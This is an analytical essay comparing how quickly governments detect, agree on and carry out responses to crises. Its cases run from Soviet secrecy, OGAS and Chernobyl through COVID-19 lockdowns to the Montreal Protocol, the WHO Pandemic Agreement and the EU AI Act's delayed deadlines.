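Between 1930 and 1941 the government issued 32,415 decrees, according to Davies, and published 3,990 of them. More than 5,000 of the unpublished decrees were available only to a handful of top officials. A ministry that needed to act on a secret Politburo decision received an extract by special courier and had to send it back. Even the rules on secrecy were secret, so officials sometimes had trouble enforcing them.

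In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison argues that secrecy first protected the regime but, beyond a certain point, weakened the state's ability to govern. Using the archive of the KGB, the security police, in Soviet Lithuania, he estimates that about a third of the office's paperwork was for keeping track of secret papers. The lists of secret documents were themselves secret, so clerks had to keep track of those too. The KGB handled more secrets than most other offices, which probably lost less time this way.

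Harrison's research on labour camps gives an example of the delay. By 1949 camp locations were so secret that managers could not legally give suppliers an address. Officials in Moscow discussed the problem for years but never solved it, and the camps carried on with improvised arrangements.

### The computer network that ministries blocked

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed to fix Soviet planning with a national computer network called OGAS, the All-State Automated System. Planners and factory managers would use it to store, exchange and process the information needed to run the whole economy, according to an extract from the historian Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* published by e-flux. The design had a central computer in Moscow, up to 200 computing centres in other cities and as many as 20,000 terminals in workplaces.

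An army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, had already tried something similar. In 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggesting that civilian planners share the armed forces' computers. His superiors intercepted the letter, and he lost his post.

Glushkov had better connections. Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964, encouraged him, but other officials had reasons to resist:

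- The Central Statistical Administration already collected the country's economic data and did not want a new organisation to take over the job.
- The Finance Ministry feared that the statisticians, its rivals, would end up running the network and the money that went with it.
- Factory managers and their ministries survived by hiding spare capacity, which accurate and immediate figures would have exposed.

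Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo at the Kremlin on 1 October 1970 (CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*). The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Kosygin were both away on state business, and their absence emboldened the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, according to The Calvert Journal. In Glushkov's account, Garbuzov praised the simple computers he had seen on poultry farms near Minsk, where they controlled lights and music to make hens lay more eggs. The Politburo adopted Garbuzov's counterproposal, which let ministries build their own computer centres but included no national network to join them.

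Nobody overruled Garbuzov, and both Kosygin and Brezhnev had reasons not to. Peters reports that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin privately that his ministry would obstruct the project if the statisticians controlled it. Kosygin needed that ministry for his other economic reforms. Brezhnev had less freedom than Stalin. In a study of his Politburo, the CIA concluded that he could speed up important business but could not override his fellow leaders on policy. Supporting OGAS would have meant a fight with powerful colleagues for benefits that might take 15 years to appear.

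During the 1970s, ministries and factories installed many separate computer systems, which often could not exchange data. Glushkov kept campaigning for the full network until he died in 1982. *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) describes the project as partly rejected, which is fairer than saying it ended in 1970.

According to MIT Press Bookstore's summary, Peters blames unregulated competition between self-interested institutions. He doesn't think the failure was inevitable, and the meeting might have gone differently if Brezhnev and Kosygin had attended. But much of what we know about that day comes from Glushkov, who had lost. The network might have worked badly anyway, because it would have depended on figures from managers who had reasons to falsify them. The case is good evidence that ministries under one-party rule can block a project for years, but it gives little reason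 to think the system would have worked.

### Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Pripyat, a town of almost 50,000 people, was about three kilometres away. Accounts differ by an hour or two on when decisions were made that evening.

| When | What happened | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, before dawn | Officials in Moscow learn of an accident, and the plant's director tells them the reactor is intact | under 4 hours |
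| 26 April, about 8 p.m. | The head of a government commission, Boris Shcherbina, reaches Pripyat | 19 hours |
| 26 April, about 10 p.m. | The commission decides to evacuate the town | 21 hours |
| 27 April, about 2 p.m. | Buses start to leave | 37 hours |
| 28 April, about 9 p.m. | State television announces the accident | 68 hours |
| 2 May | Leaders decide to clear everyone within 30 km | 6 days |
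| 14 May | The party leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, speaks about it on television | 18 days |

Everyone at the Chernobyl plant noticed the explosion, so the first delay came in reporting it. The director, Viktor Bryukhanov, passed on readings from instruments whose scale stopped at 3.6 roentgens per hour. A civil defence officer at the plant had measured more than 200 with a better instrument, but Bryukhanov did not believe him. Bryukhanov may have been sincere, because Soviet engineers had been taught that this type of reactor could not explode. It was also much safer for him to give his superiors the false report they wanted to hear than a true one.

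Reaching agreement took most of the remaining daylight. Local officials would not evacuate the town without permission from Moscow, so they waited for Shcherbina. His advisers still disagreed after he arrived. The first radioactive cloud had largely missed the town, and residents had not yet received the dose at which the rules required evacuation, so a cautious official in a democracy might have hesitated too.

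Once the order came, drivers emptied the town in about three hours, using more than 1,000 buses that officials had brought from Kyiv overnight. By then its people had spent a day and a half there without an official warning, many of them outdoors.

The silence towards everyone else was deliberate. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive particles on the morning of 28 April, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet announcement that evening was a few sentences long. Kyiv held its usual May Day parade three days later.

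When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania had an accident in March 1979, a local radio station reported trouble about four and a half hours after it began. The governor waited 56 hours before advising pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, longer than it took for the buses to leave Pripyat. The American reactor released far less radiation, so he had less reason to hurry. Still, the Soviet government moved people sooner and told the public much later, which would fit if the efficiency and information hypotheses are each right about different steps.

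### Moving the factories in 1941

The Soviet government could also do an enormous job in months. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941 and advanced towards the regions where most Soviet heavy industry stood. Two days later the leadership set up an Evacuation Council to move factories and people east. On 30 June Stalin created the State Defence Committee, whose orders bound every party, government and military body.

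By the official count, 1,523 industrial enterprises moved east between July and November. Workers took apart the Zaporizhstal steelworks in Ukraine in about six weeks, sometimes under shellfire, and loaded it onto about 8,000 railway wagons. In December the tank factory from Kharkiv assembled its first 25 tanks in the Urals, less than ten weeks after its staff left Kharkiv.

The evacuation was often chaotic. Trains went missing and machines rusted beside the tracks. By November, industrial output had fallen by more than half, partly because the Germans had captured territory. The economic historian Mark Harrison showed in *Soviet Planning in Peace and War* (1985) that much of the evacuation was improvised, because the government had no adequate plan for a deep retreat.

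Stalin was one reason the Soviet leadership responded late to the German invasion in June 1941. Intelligence officers had warned him repeatedly that Germany was about to attack, and five days before the invasion he scrawled an obscenity on a report from a source in the German air force. In June he also rejected a proposal to prepare to evacuate part of Moscow's population. The leadership took two days to act after the invasion, but its response took months if counted from the warnings, and Stalin himself caused that longer delay.

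### Why the evacuation was faster

In 1941 every ministry had the same overriding goal, and a factory director who didn't help with the move would lose his plant to the Germans. Helping therefore served his own interests, whereas a minister in the OGAS dispute protected his by refusing to help.

The Evacuation Council had one task and could call on the railways, the army and local party officials to carry it out. Glushkov had an institute and the sympathy of some leaders, but he could not order the Finance Ministry to pay or the statisticians to share their data.

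Results were also easy to see. An inspector could count wagons leaving and tanks arriving, and a general at the front would complain if the tanks didn't come. Finding out whether a computer network had improved the economy would have taken years, and the people reporting its results would have had an interest in the answer. At Chernobyl, buses were also easy to count, and the evacuation by bus went well, but radiation could be detected only with a suitable instrument, so officials could misjudge or deny it.

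Wartime decisions were also faster partly because the leadership delegated more, which Stalin had found very hard to do in peacetime. A decree of 1 July 1941 let ministers move materials and money between their factories without approval. According to Wheatcroft's figures, the number of items the Politburo handled fell from 3,301 in 1940 to 1,211 in 1942. But the State Defence Committee took over much of the work and issued nearly 10,000 orders by the end of the war, so the drop doesn't mean that the top leaders had less to do.

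Elected governments can also manage this sort of effort. American carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and switched to weapons.

### From Stalin to his successors

Stalin's rule was personalist, while his successors mostly shared power with other senior party figures. This difference mattered most for how much agreement a decision needed. Stalin could have approved or rejected OGAS quickly. In the early 1930s, for example, officials in heavy industry proposed using market prices to allocate materials. The leadership soon abandoned the reforms, and the Politburo dismissed the editor of a newspaper that had published the boldest ideas. The eight years of indecision over OGAS are more typical of a committee whose members avoid opposing one another.

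The labels exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Wheatcroft argues that Stalin worked quite collegially for most of his rule. Vyacheslav Molotov, his head of government for years, was present for 77% of the time Stalin spent with visitors in his office between 1930 and 1953. Stalin listened to colleagues like Molotov but did not need their consent.

Stalin had officials shot, while Brezhnev usually let them keep their jobs for decades. Officials who reported bad news under Brezhnev therefore had less reason to fear for their lives, but they could still lose their careers, and a boss who expected to stay for 20 years had plenty of time to take revenge. Officials were still in the habit of waiting for Moscow in 1986, as those in Pripyat showed.

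Secrecy lasted through every change of leader until Gorbachev's reforms. In September 1957, under Khrushchev, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a weapons plant in the Urals. Officials evacuated about 10,000 people from the contaminated area over the next two years, most of them many months after the explosion. The government did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

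## How fast governments acted on COVID-19

COVID-19 allows a more direct comparison of political systems than nuclear accidents or food scandals do, because in early 2020 almost every government faced the same new virus within a few weeks and chose from the same short list of measures, such as closing schools, banning gatherings and ordering people to stay at home. Researchers at Oxford University recorded the measures of more than 180 countries day by day in the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, so others could compare when each government acted.

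China has to be treated separately, because it had to discover the disease. Every other government had at least some warning from Wuhan.

### Wuhan before the lockdown

The first known patients fell ill in the second week of December 2019. For more than two weeks nobody connected them, since pneumonia is common in winter and each hospital saw only a few cases. On 26 December Zhang Jixian, a lung doctor who had worked through the SARS epidemic of 2003, examined an elderly couple whose lung scans were unusual. She persuaded their son, who felt well, to have a scan too, and his scan showed the same pattern. She reported the cases the next day.

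| Step | What happened | Date | Days after Zhang's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and report | Zhang's hospital informs the district disease control centre | 27 December | 0 |
| Report | Wuhan's health commission publicly announces 27 cases of pneumonia | 31 December | 4 |
| Agree | The party's top leaders discuss the outbreak, by their own later account | 7 January | 11 |
| Agree | The health minister warns provincial officials in a closed teleconference | 14 January | 18 |
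| Agree | A government expert says on television that the virus spreads between people | 20 January | 24 |
| Order and carry out | Wuhan closes its transport links and confines its residents to the city | 23 January | 27 |

The response therefore took 27 days from the first report by a local doctor, or about 45 days from the first known illness. Noticing the outbreak took less than three weeks, faster than the three to four weeks American investigators usually need to link an illness to contaminated food. The news also reached Beijing quickly, and national experts arrived in Wuhan on 31 December.

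Most of the avoidable delay came in the next three weeks, when officials kept what they knew from the public and many doctors. On 3 January police made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates in a private chat, sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. On the same day the national health commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. A team in Shanghai had the virus's genetic sequence by 5 January and released it on 11 January without waiting for approval. Governments later addressed the rapid sharing of such data in the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

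After SARS, China had built a computer system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, but local officials told Wuhan's doctors to get approval before entering cases. The first official case definition required a link to one seafood market, so doctors could not count patients who had caught the virus from a relative. Wuhan's reported total stayed at 41 cases from 11 to 16 January, while Hubei's provincial legislature held its annual meeting. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that he had needed authorisation from above to release information.

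The leaders' role is harder to judge. According to *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020), by the political scientist David Stasavage, the Politburo Standing Committee adopted a principle of "prevention and control" on 7 January. But the official report of the January meeting did not mention the virus, and the party disclosed the decision only in February, when it had reason to show that Xi Jinping had acted early. If the later account is true, the leadership knew of the outbreak for 16 days before the lockdown, and local concealment explains only part of the delay. Otherwise, bad news took much longer to reach the top than the party admits.

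A quick lockdown order helps little if the warning comes late. If unchecked infections double every six days, they would multiply by 16 in the 24 days between Zhang's report and the television announcement, and grow by about 40% in the three days between the announcement and the lockdown.

China still responded faster than it had to SARS, which appeared in Guangdong in November 2002. The government did not admit the true scale of that epidemic until April 2003. The same party ruled both times, so the political system alone can't determine how the government responds.

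### From the order to the hospital beds

Officials announced the Wuhan lockdown at about two in the morning on 23 January 2020, and it began at ten. Within days, similar restrictions covered most of Hubei, a province of almost 60 million people. Officials did not have to persuade a court or a legislature, and Stasavage stresses that the Communist Party did not have to show that the measure was legal.

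About five million people had already left Wuhan when the lockdown began, by the mayor's estimate, many of them for the Lunar New Year holiday. Officials acted so quickly that they stopped public transport before arranging other ways for patients to reach hospital. People with fevers queued for hours in crowded waiting rooms. The city did not lift the lockdown until 8 April.

Wuhan's Huoshenshan hospital, with 1,000 beds, took its first patients on 4 February, 12 days after the order to build it. Its engineers modelled it on a hospital that Beijing had built in seven days during the SARS outbreak, using drawings sent by that hospital's designers. Wuhan also turned stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 temporary hospitals, which treated about 12,000 people with milder illness.

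A democracy could match China's hospital construction. The British government announced a temporary hospital in a London conference centre on 24 March 2020 and opened it ten days later. It treated only 54 patients that spring, partly because it lacked nurses. China had sent more than 40,000 health workers to Hubei from other provinces and the army. This was probably a greater feat than building the hospitals, and harder for an elected government to copy.

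### Stasavage's historical argument

Stasavage argues that Wuhan fits a pattern at least a thousand years old. Autocracies with a capable bureaucracy can act forcefully from the centre, but they can also ignore an emergency and suppress news of it. Democracies find it hard to hide a threat, but they may respond slowly or badly because their power is dispersed.

He illustrates this with famines, because rulers before modern medicine could do little about epidemics. When drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze valley in 1012, the Chinese emperor Zhenzong obtained 30,000 bushels of a fast-ripening, drought-resistant rice and sent it to the affected areas with officials to teach farmers to grow it. But in 862, when drought and locusts struck two other provinces, the emperor Yizong kept requisitioning their food for his armies in the south.

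England had a parliament when a great famine began in 1315. Edward II could not conceal the hunger, and he tried to limit prices and grain exports. But he directly commanded only a few dozen officials, and merchants seem to have done largely as they liked.

In the English case, Edward struggled both because he had to share power and because he lacked a bureaucracy. An absolute king with a few dozen officials would have struggled just as much. Modern democracies have the officials that Edward lacked. Stasavage recognises that South Korea, Taiwan and Germany controlled the virus well in 2020 through early testing and contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected). Russia's government, by contrast, reacted quickly at first, then played down the problem and left it to regional governors.

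He considers three ways for democracies to act faster: giving a leader emergency powers, leaving the response to local governments, and investing beforehand in the ability to prevent an outbreak. He prefers prevention because a leader may refuse to give up emergency powers and local action may not be enough. But voters may reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preventing one they never see.

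### Which governments imposed restrictions sooner

Early comparisons supported the efficiency hypothesis. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, looked at how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces or ordered people to stay at home. Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most firmly established democracies were especially slow. Cheibub and colleagues concluded that entrenched rights are hard to override. But many democracies took the same steps once the threat of death became severe enough, and the large differences among democracies were unexplained. Piazza and Stronko, in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, also found that authoritarian governments moved faster from their first reported cases to their strictest measures, although those measures were no stricter than those of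 democracies.

Schmotz and Tansey (2023), in *Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19*, tested this result much more rigorously. They studied eight kinds of restriction and three kinds of economic support in 186 countries up to June 2021. For each day, they estimated how likely a government that had not yet adopted a measure was to adopt it, and compared this likelihood between liberal democracies and three less democratic types of government. They ran 3,696 statistical models, varying the definition of democracy, the day they started counting from, and the other national characteristics they controlled for.

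Almost none of Schmotz and Tansey's models showed a consistent difference in speed between political systems. Some gaps that appeared in simple comparisons disappeared once they allowed for factors such as national income, the quality of administration and the number of infections. There were a few exceptions, such as autocracies without multiparty elections being quicker to impose the strictest workplace closures, but with so many measures and models, a few such results could easily arise by chance. Schmotz and Tansey suggest that the crisis put all governments under such pressure that the usual differences between political systems mattered less.

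*COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023), a review of 94 articles on democracy and the pandemic, describes an equally mixed picture. One comparison of 168 countries found no major difference in the time from the first case to strict isolation rules. Another, of 156 countries, found that the most democratic governments had the mildest restrictions and the shortest response times. In a third, of 125 countries, non-democracies had stricter rules before their first case, but democracies caught up within about a week of their own first case.

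Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. Suppose two governments close their schools on 15 March, but one country found its first case on 1 February and the other on 10 March. The first government took 43 days and the second took five if we count from each country's first case, but both took 45 days if we count from 30 January, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. Rich democracies with busy airports and good laboratories tended to find the virus early, so counting from the first case can make them look slow.

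A late closure can also be a deliberate choice. Singapore began screening travellers from Wuhan in the first days of January 2020, before it had any cases, but did not close its schools until 75 days after its first case. Its education minister explained the delay by saying that the country still had other options. El Salvador had few other options, and its elected president ordered schools to close before the country had detected a case.

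Among as many as 170 countries, when those in the same region and at a similar stage of the outbreak were compared, each additional point on a ten-point scale of democracy was associated with a roughly 35% higher likelihood of closing schools on any given day. Each additional point for the quality of administration was associated with a roughly 32% lower likelihood. Elected politicians may have feared blame for acting too late, while capable officials could test and trace instead of closing schools. The date of a school closure therefore reflects a government's strategy as well as its speed.

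### Copying the neighbours

Some governments reached agreement faster by copying others. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined five measures in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020: closing schools, closing workplaces, closing public transport, cancelling public events and restricting movement. Four of the five spread to about 80% of member countries within two weeks in March, although the countries differed widely in infection numbers, population age and hospital preparedness.

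Sebhatu and colleagues found that a country acted sooner when more of its neighbours had already done so, even after allowing for its own epidemic, population and health system. This suggests that governments were copying each other as well as responding to the same danger. Stronger democracies were slower to begin but more responsive to what nearby countries did. Ministers who copy a neighbour don't have to defend an untried idea, or explain to voters why other countries are protecting their people and theirs isn't.

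This test is imperfect because infections, as well as policies, spread between neighbouring countries. A government that sees hospitals filling up across the border may expect the same at home before official case counts show it. Sebhatu and colleagues also counted a measure only when it applied to a whole country. In federations such as the United States and Germany, states closed schools themselves, so the national date can be long after most schools had closed.

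Copying is fast, but it can spread a measure to places that don't need it yet. Bans on public events were among the most widely adopted measures, although influential simulations from Imperial College London in March suggested they would have relatively little effect on deaths. The similar dates therefore show that governments could agree on a measure within days once other countries had made it look normal, but not that each had judged its own situation quickly and well.

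### Strict rules and actual behaviour

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2023), in *Disease and democracy*, compared daily records of lockdown rules and people's movements in more than 130 countries from March to May 2020. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns and relied more on contact tracing than democracies did, but they did not reduce travel more. People complied better where voters could hold the government to account.

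An earlier version of the study, *Democracy, culture, and contagion*, covered 111 countries and found that the same rules reduced travel by about 20% more in democracies than in autocracies. If rules reduced travel by 30% in an autocracy, they would reduce it by about 36% in a democracy. According to a summary on VoxEU, the result held when Frey and colleagues allowed for income, state capacity and experience of past epidemics, but these correlations do not prove cause and effect.

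People in democracies may have been more willing to cooperate with one another. The Oxford Martin School's *Autocratic regimes less effective than democracies in responding to COVID-19* (2023) reports an estimate that social capital, meaning trust and habits of cooperation, is about 30% higher there. But people who read about full hospitals may also stay at home whatever the rules, so a drop in travel doesn't show whether they are obeying an order or protecting themselves.

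*The Political Economy of Lockdown* (Besley and Dray, 2022) found that governments and citizens responded to rising deaths only in countries with free media. This responsiveness accounted for 40% of the difference in lockdown decisions and movement between countries with free and censored media. Income, education and even democracy did not explain it. The finding supports the information hypothesis and suggests that an elected government that controls the press could lose much of the advantage.

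### What else differed between countries

How fast a government acted depended a great deal on when the virus arrived. Northern Italy had a large outbreak before its neighbours knew what to look for. Governments that first faced the virus in late March could learn from Italy's experience, and many of them were poor or authoritarian. Anyone comparing regions can easily mistake the advantage of a later outbreak for greater decisiveness.

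Taiwan and South Korea had prepared for epidemics after SARS and after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease. On 31 December 2019, an official at Taiwan's disease control agency read a copy of Li Wenliang's warning on a public message board, and Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan that day. Experience with earlier outbreaks explains this speed better than democracy does, because many other democracies did nothing for two months.

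Administrative capacity varies among both democracies and authoritarian states. Burundi's authoritarian government, which had little ability to contain the virus, expelled WHO officials. President Rodrigo Duterte imposed a severe lockdown in the Philippines, but Stasavage argues that the state could not follow it with the kind of testing and tracing that China carried out.

Unreliable figures affect almost every comparison. Democracies reported far more deaths per person than autocracies, which could mean they handled the disease worse or counted more honestly. Estimates based on excess deaths, those above the number expected in a normal year, suggest that underreporting by autocracies explains most of the gap. But an analysis published by Transforming Society accounted for government transparency, the quality of death records and testing capacity, and still found fewer deaths in autocracies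 up to September 2020.

McMann and Tisch found that democracies prevented more deaths per person, largely because corrupt officials in non-democracies undermined controls and treatment. A later study by Ha et al. started from the observation that political system had no obvious relationship to success in the pandemic. Deaths are a poor measure of how fast governments acted, because they also depend on age, health care and luck.

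### Leaving zero-COVID

After the Wuhan outbreak, China tried to stop every new outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. For two years this worked very well. By November 2022 China had officially recorded a little over 5,000 deaths, while the United States had passed a million. The policy's slogan, "dynamic zero-COVID", came to stand for the merits of the political system and of Xi, who had told the head of the WHO in January 2020 that he was personally directing the response.

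The Omicron variant spread too easily for the earlier controls to contain. In February and March 2022 it got past Hong Kong's controls and killed thousands of people, most of them elderly and many unvaccinated. Shanghai confined about 25 million residents for roughly two months that spring, and some ran short of food. By March, only about half of people over 80 on the mainland had received two vaccine doses. In May, researchers at Fudan University and their colleagues estimated that an uncontrolled wave could cause about 1.5 million deaths, and they recommended vaccinating older people and stocking antiviral drugs.

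China therefore had good reason to prepare an exit from zero-COVID, but its leaders made discussing one risky. On 5 May the Politburo Standing Committee told officials to fight all words and acts that distorted, doubted or denied the policy. When the head of the WHO called the policy unsustainable a few days later, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. As with Mao's policies, doubting zero-COVID looked like doubting the leader. Local governments spent heavily on testing, while vaccination of the elderly advanced slowly. In October Xi defended the policy at the party congress that gave him a third term.

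The change came in stages:

- On 11 November the government shortened quarantine and stopped tracing the contacts of contacts, though it kept the slogan.
- On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, where residents had lived under restrictions for more than three months. Many Chinese believed that the controls had hindered their escape, which officials denied. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities that weekend, and some people called on Xi to resign.
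- On 7 December the government let people with mild infections stay at home and ended most compulsory testing.
- On 8 January 2023 it dropped quarantine for travellers entering the country.

The main reversal thus came 13 days after the fire, 26 days after the first relaxation, and more than eight months after Shanghai's lockdown began. The protests probably hastened the decision, but they were not its only cause. Officials had begun to loosen the rules before the fire, daily reported infections reached a record of about 40,000 by 27 November, and many local governments were running out of money. The spread of the virus might have forced an end to the policy within weeks even without the protests.

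Once the order came, officials dismantled the system faster than they prepared for the wave of infections that would follow. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine, and about a third of people over 80 were still not fully vaccinated. The government reported roughly 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months. In February 2023 the leadership declared a "decisive victory", which let it drop the slogan without admitting a mistake.

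Other governments gave up on eliminating COVID-19 much sooner than China did. New Zealand's prime minister announced a gradual retreat in October 2021, 48 days after the Delta variant appeared there, and her government made the next steps depend on vaccination. Vietnam, a one-party communist state like China, also abandoned elimination that month. Its controls had failed against Delta while China's still worked, so the two governments did not face the same choice. But Vietnam's leaders had not identified the policy with one man, and the comparison suggests that personalist rule did more than party rule to delay China's exit.

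### Detection, agreement and execution

What happened in Wuhan supports the information hypothesis about detection, but even a free press cannot report infections that nobody has tested for. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and federal rules delayed other laboratories from using their own. Researchers in Seattle who were collecting swabs for a flu study found a local infection late that month only by testing without approval. By then the virus had been spreading in the area for weeks. American officials had little to conceal, and ordinary regulation caused their delay.

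Authoritarian governments had less of an advantage in reaching agreement than the efficiency hypothesis predicts. Italy's elected government closed off 11 towns two days after doctors found the first local case, and locked down the whole country 16 days after that. It acted by decree, so parliament did not have to vote first. In the United States, governors held much of the power to order such measures, and some never told residents to stay at home. Concentrated power helped China impose a lockdown on a scale no country had tried before, but it also let one leader who was committed to the policy keep it in place after the harm it caused had become clear.

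How well governments carried out their measures depended on the task. China was exceptionally good at tasks that officials could order and count, such as moving staff, building wards and enforcing isolation. It could close a city of 11 million in eight hours. Measures that relied on millions of private decisions worked at least as well in democracies. For example, after two years China had not finished persuading frightened old people to accept a vaccine.

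## Agreements between states: ozone, pandemics and AI

In March 2020 governments copied one another's lockdowns within days, without negotiating. Written agreements between states usually take years because they add steps to the decision chain. Each government first has to agree at home on a mandate, which tells its delegates what they may accept. If another country proposes something outside the mandate, the delegates have to consult their government, whose ministries may bargain again. Most treaties then need ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound, which often requires a vote in parliament.

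Many conferences decide by consensus, which gives every state present a veto. Suppose 190 states attend and each has a 1% chance of objecting to a text. If they decide independently, no state objects about 15% of the time, compared with 90% for a meeting of ten states. Real conferences reach agreement more often because states act in blocs, put pressure on the last few objectors, and can choose wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

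No authority above the states can force them to join an agreement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI: each country can slow only its own development.

The table counts the months from the decision to negotiate or, for the European Union (EU), from the first official proposal.

| Agreement | Start | Adopted | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 (30 months) | January 1989 (45 months) |
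| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 (42 months) | not yet (60 months by December 2026) |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 (37 months) | December 2027 and August 2028 (79 and 87 months) |

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs, but they began work on a protocol that would. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after that report, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The first limit on CFCs, a freeze,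 applied from that July, 15 years after the 1974 warning.

The protocol had unusual advantages. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a producer that stayed out would lose customers. The protocol could enter into force once 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a small country could not hold it up.

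Ozone loss also had a simple name and picture. Satellite maps showed a "hole" over Antarctica, which people could understand without knowing any chemistry. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates did not discuss the hole, because scientists had not yet established what caused it. The image may have influenced voters and companies more than it influenced the text of the treaty.

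The treaty's designers also made it easier to strengthen. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind everyone without another ratification. The 1987 text required members to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. By 1992 the rich countries had agreed to stop producing them by 1996.

Climate change lacked most of these advantages. When governments adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992, fossil fuels supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy and had no cheap substitute. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 took more than seven years to enter into force, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 took less than 11 months, faster than the Montreal Protocol, but it lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing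 it. A treaty can enter into force quickly because it requires little of its members. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The members of the World Health Organization decided on 1 December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, 23 months after Wuhan announced its first cases. They planned to finish by May 2024, missed that date and adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025.

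The hardest dispute was over what poorer countries would get in return for supplying samples and genetic data from new pathogens, which vaccine makers need quickly. These countries wanted a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. Under the agreement's general terms, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. An annex would settle the details, including what contracts companies would sign and what would happen if they broke them. This made it possible to adopt the agreement in 2025 but left much of the disagreement to a later negotiation, as the Fourteen Points had done with Europe's borders.

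Members set a deadline of May 2026 for the annex. No state can sign the pandemic agreement until the WHO's assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 and still took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, even if members finish the annex on time, the pandemic agreement would enter into force no sooner than early 2028, more than six years after they decided to negotiate it.

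The same governments agreed on a related change sooner. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, to create a new highest level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments bind every member that does not reject them in time, and they took effect for most countries in September 2025, less than 16 months after adoption. The United States rejected them and is therefore not bound by them.

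Both texts concern future pandemics, and governments felt less pressure to finish them as COVID-19 faded. States fought COVID-19 itself with national measures and purchase contracts, so neither timeline measures how fast they responded to it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU should be faster than an ordinary conference. Its members have given a shared legislature the power to bind them, so its regulations need no national ratification. In most areas, including this one, the Council, where the national governments vote, can approve a law with the support of 15 of the 27 member states if they represent 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also agree.

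The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. National governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The two sides reached a deal that December, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most duties were to apply later, to give companies time to prepare. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

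The EU postponed both dates. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and companies complained that they could not comply with requirements nobody had yet specified. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

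The first group of duties will therefore take effect six years and seven months after the proposal, and the second group after seven years and three months, if the EU doesn't postpone them again. About half of this time falls after the act entered into force, when governments had already agreed. The EU passed the postponement in only eight months, so its institutions can legislate fairly quickly when a change is narrow and removes an immediate burden.

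These totals overstate the delay for the most capable systems. The act's ban on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks.

The 2021 proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, so legislators had to add rules for them halfway through the legislative process. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. They report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take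 a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

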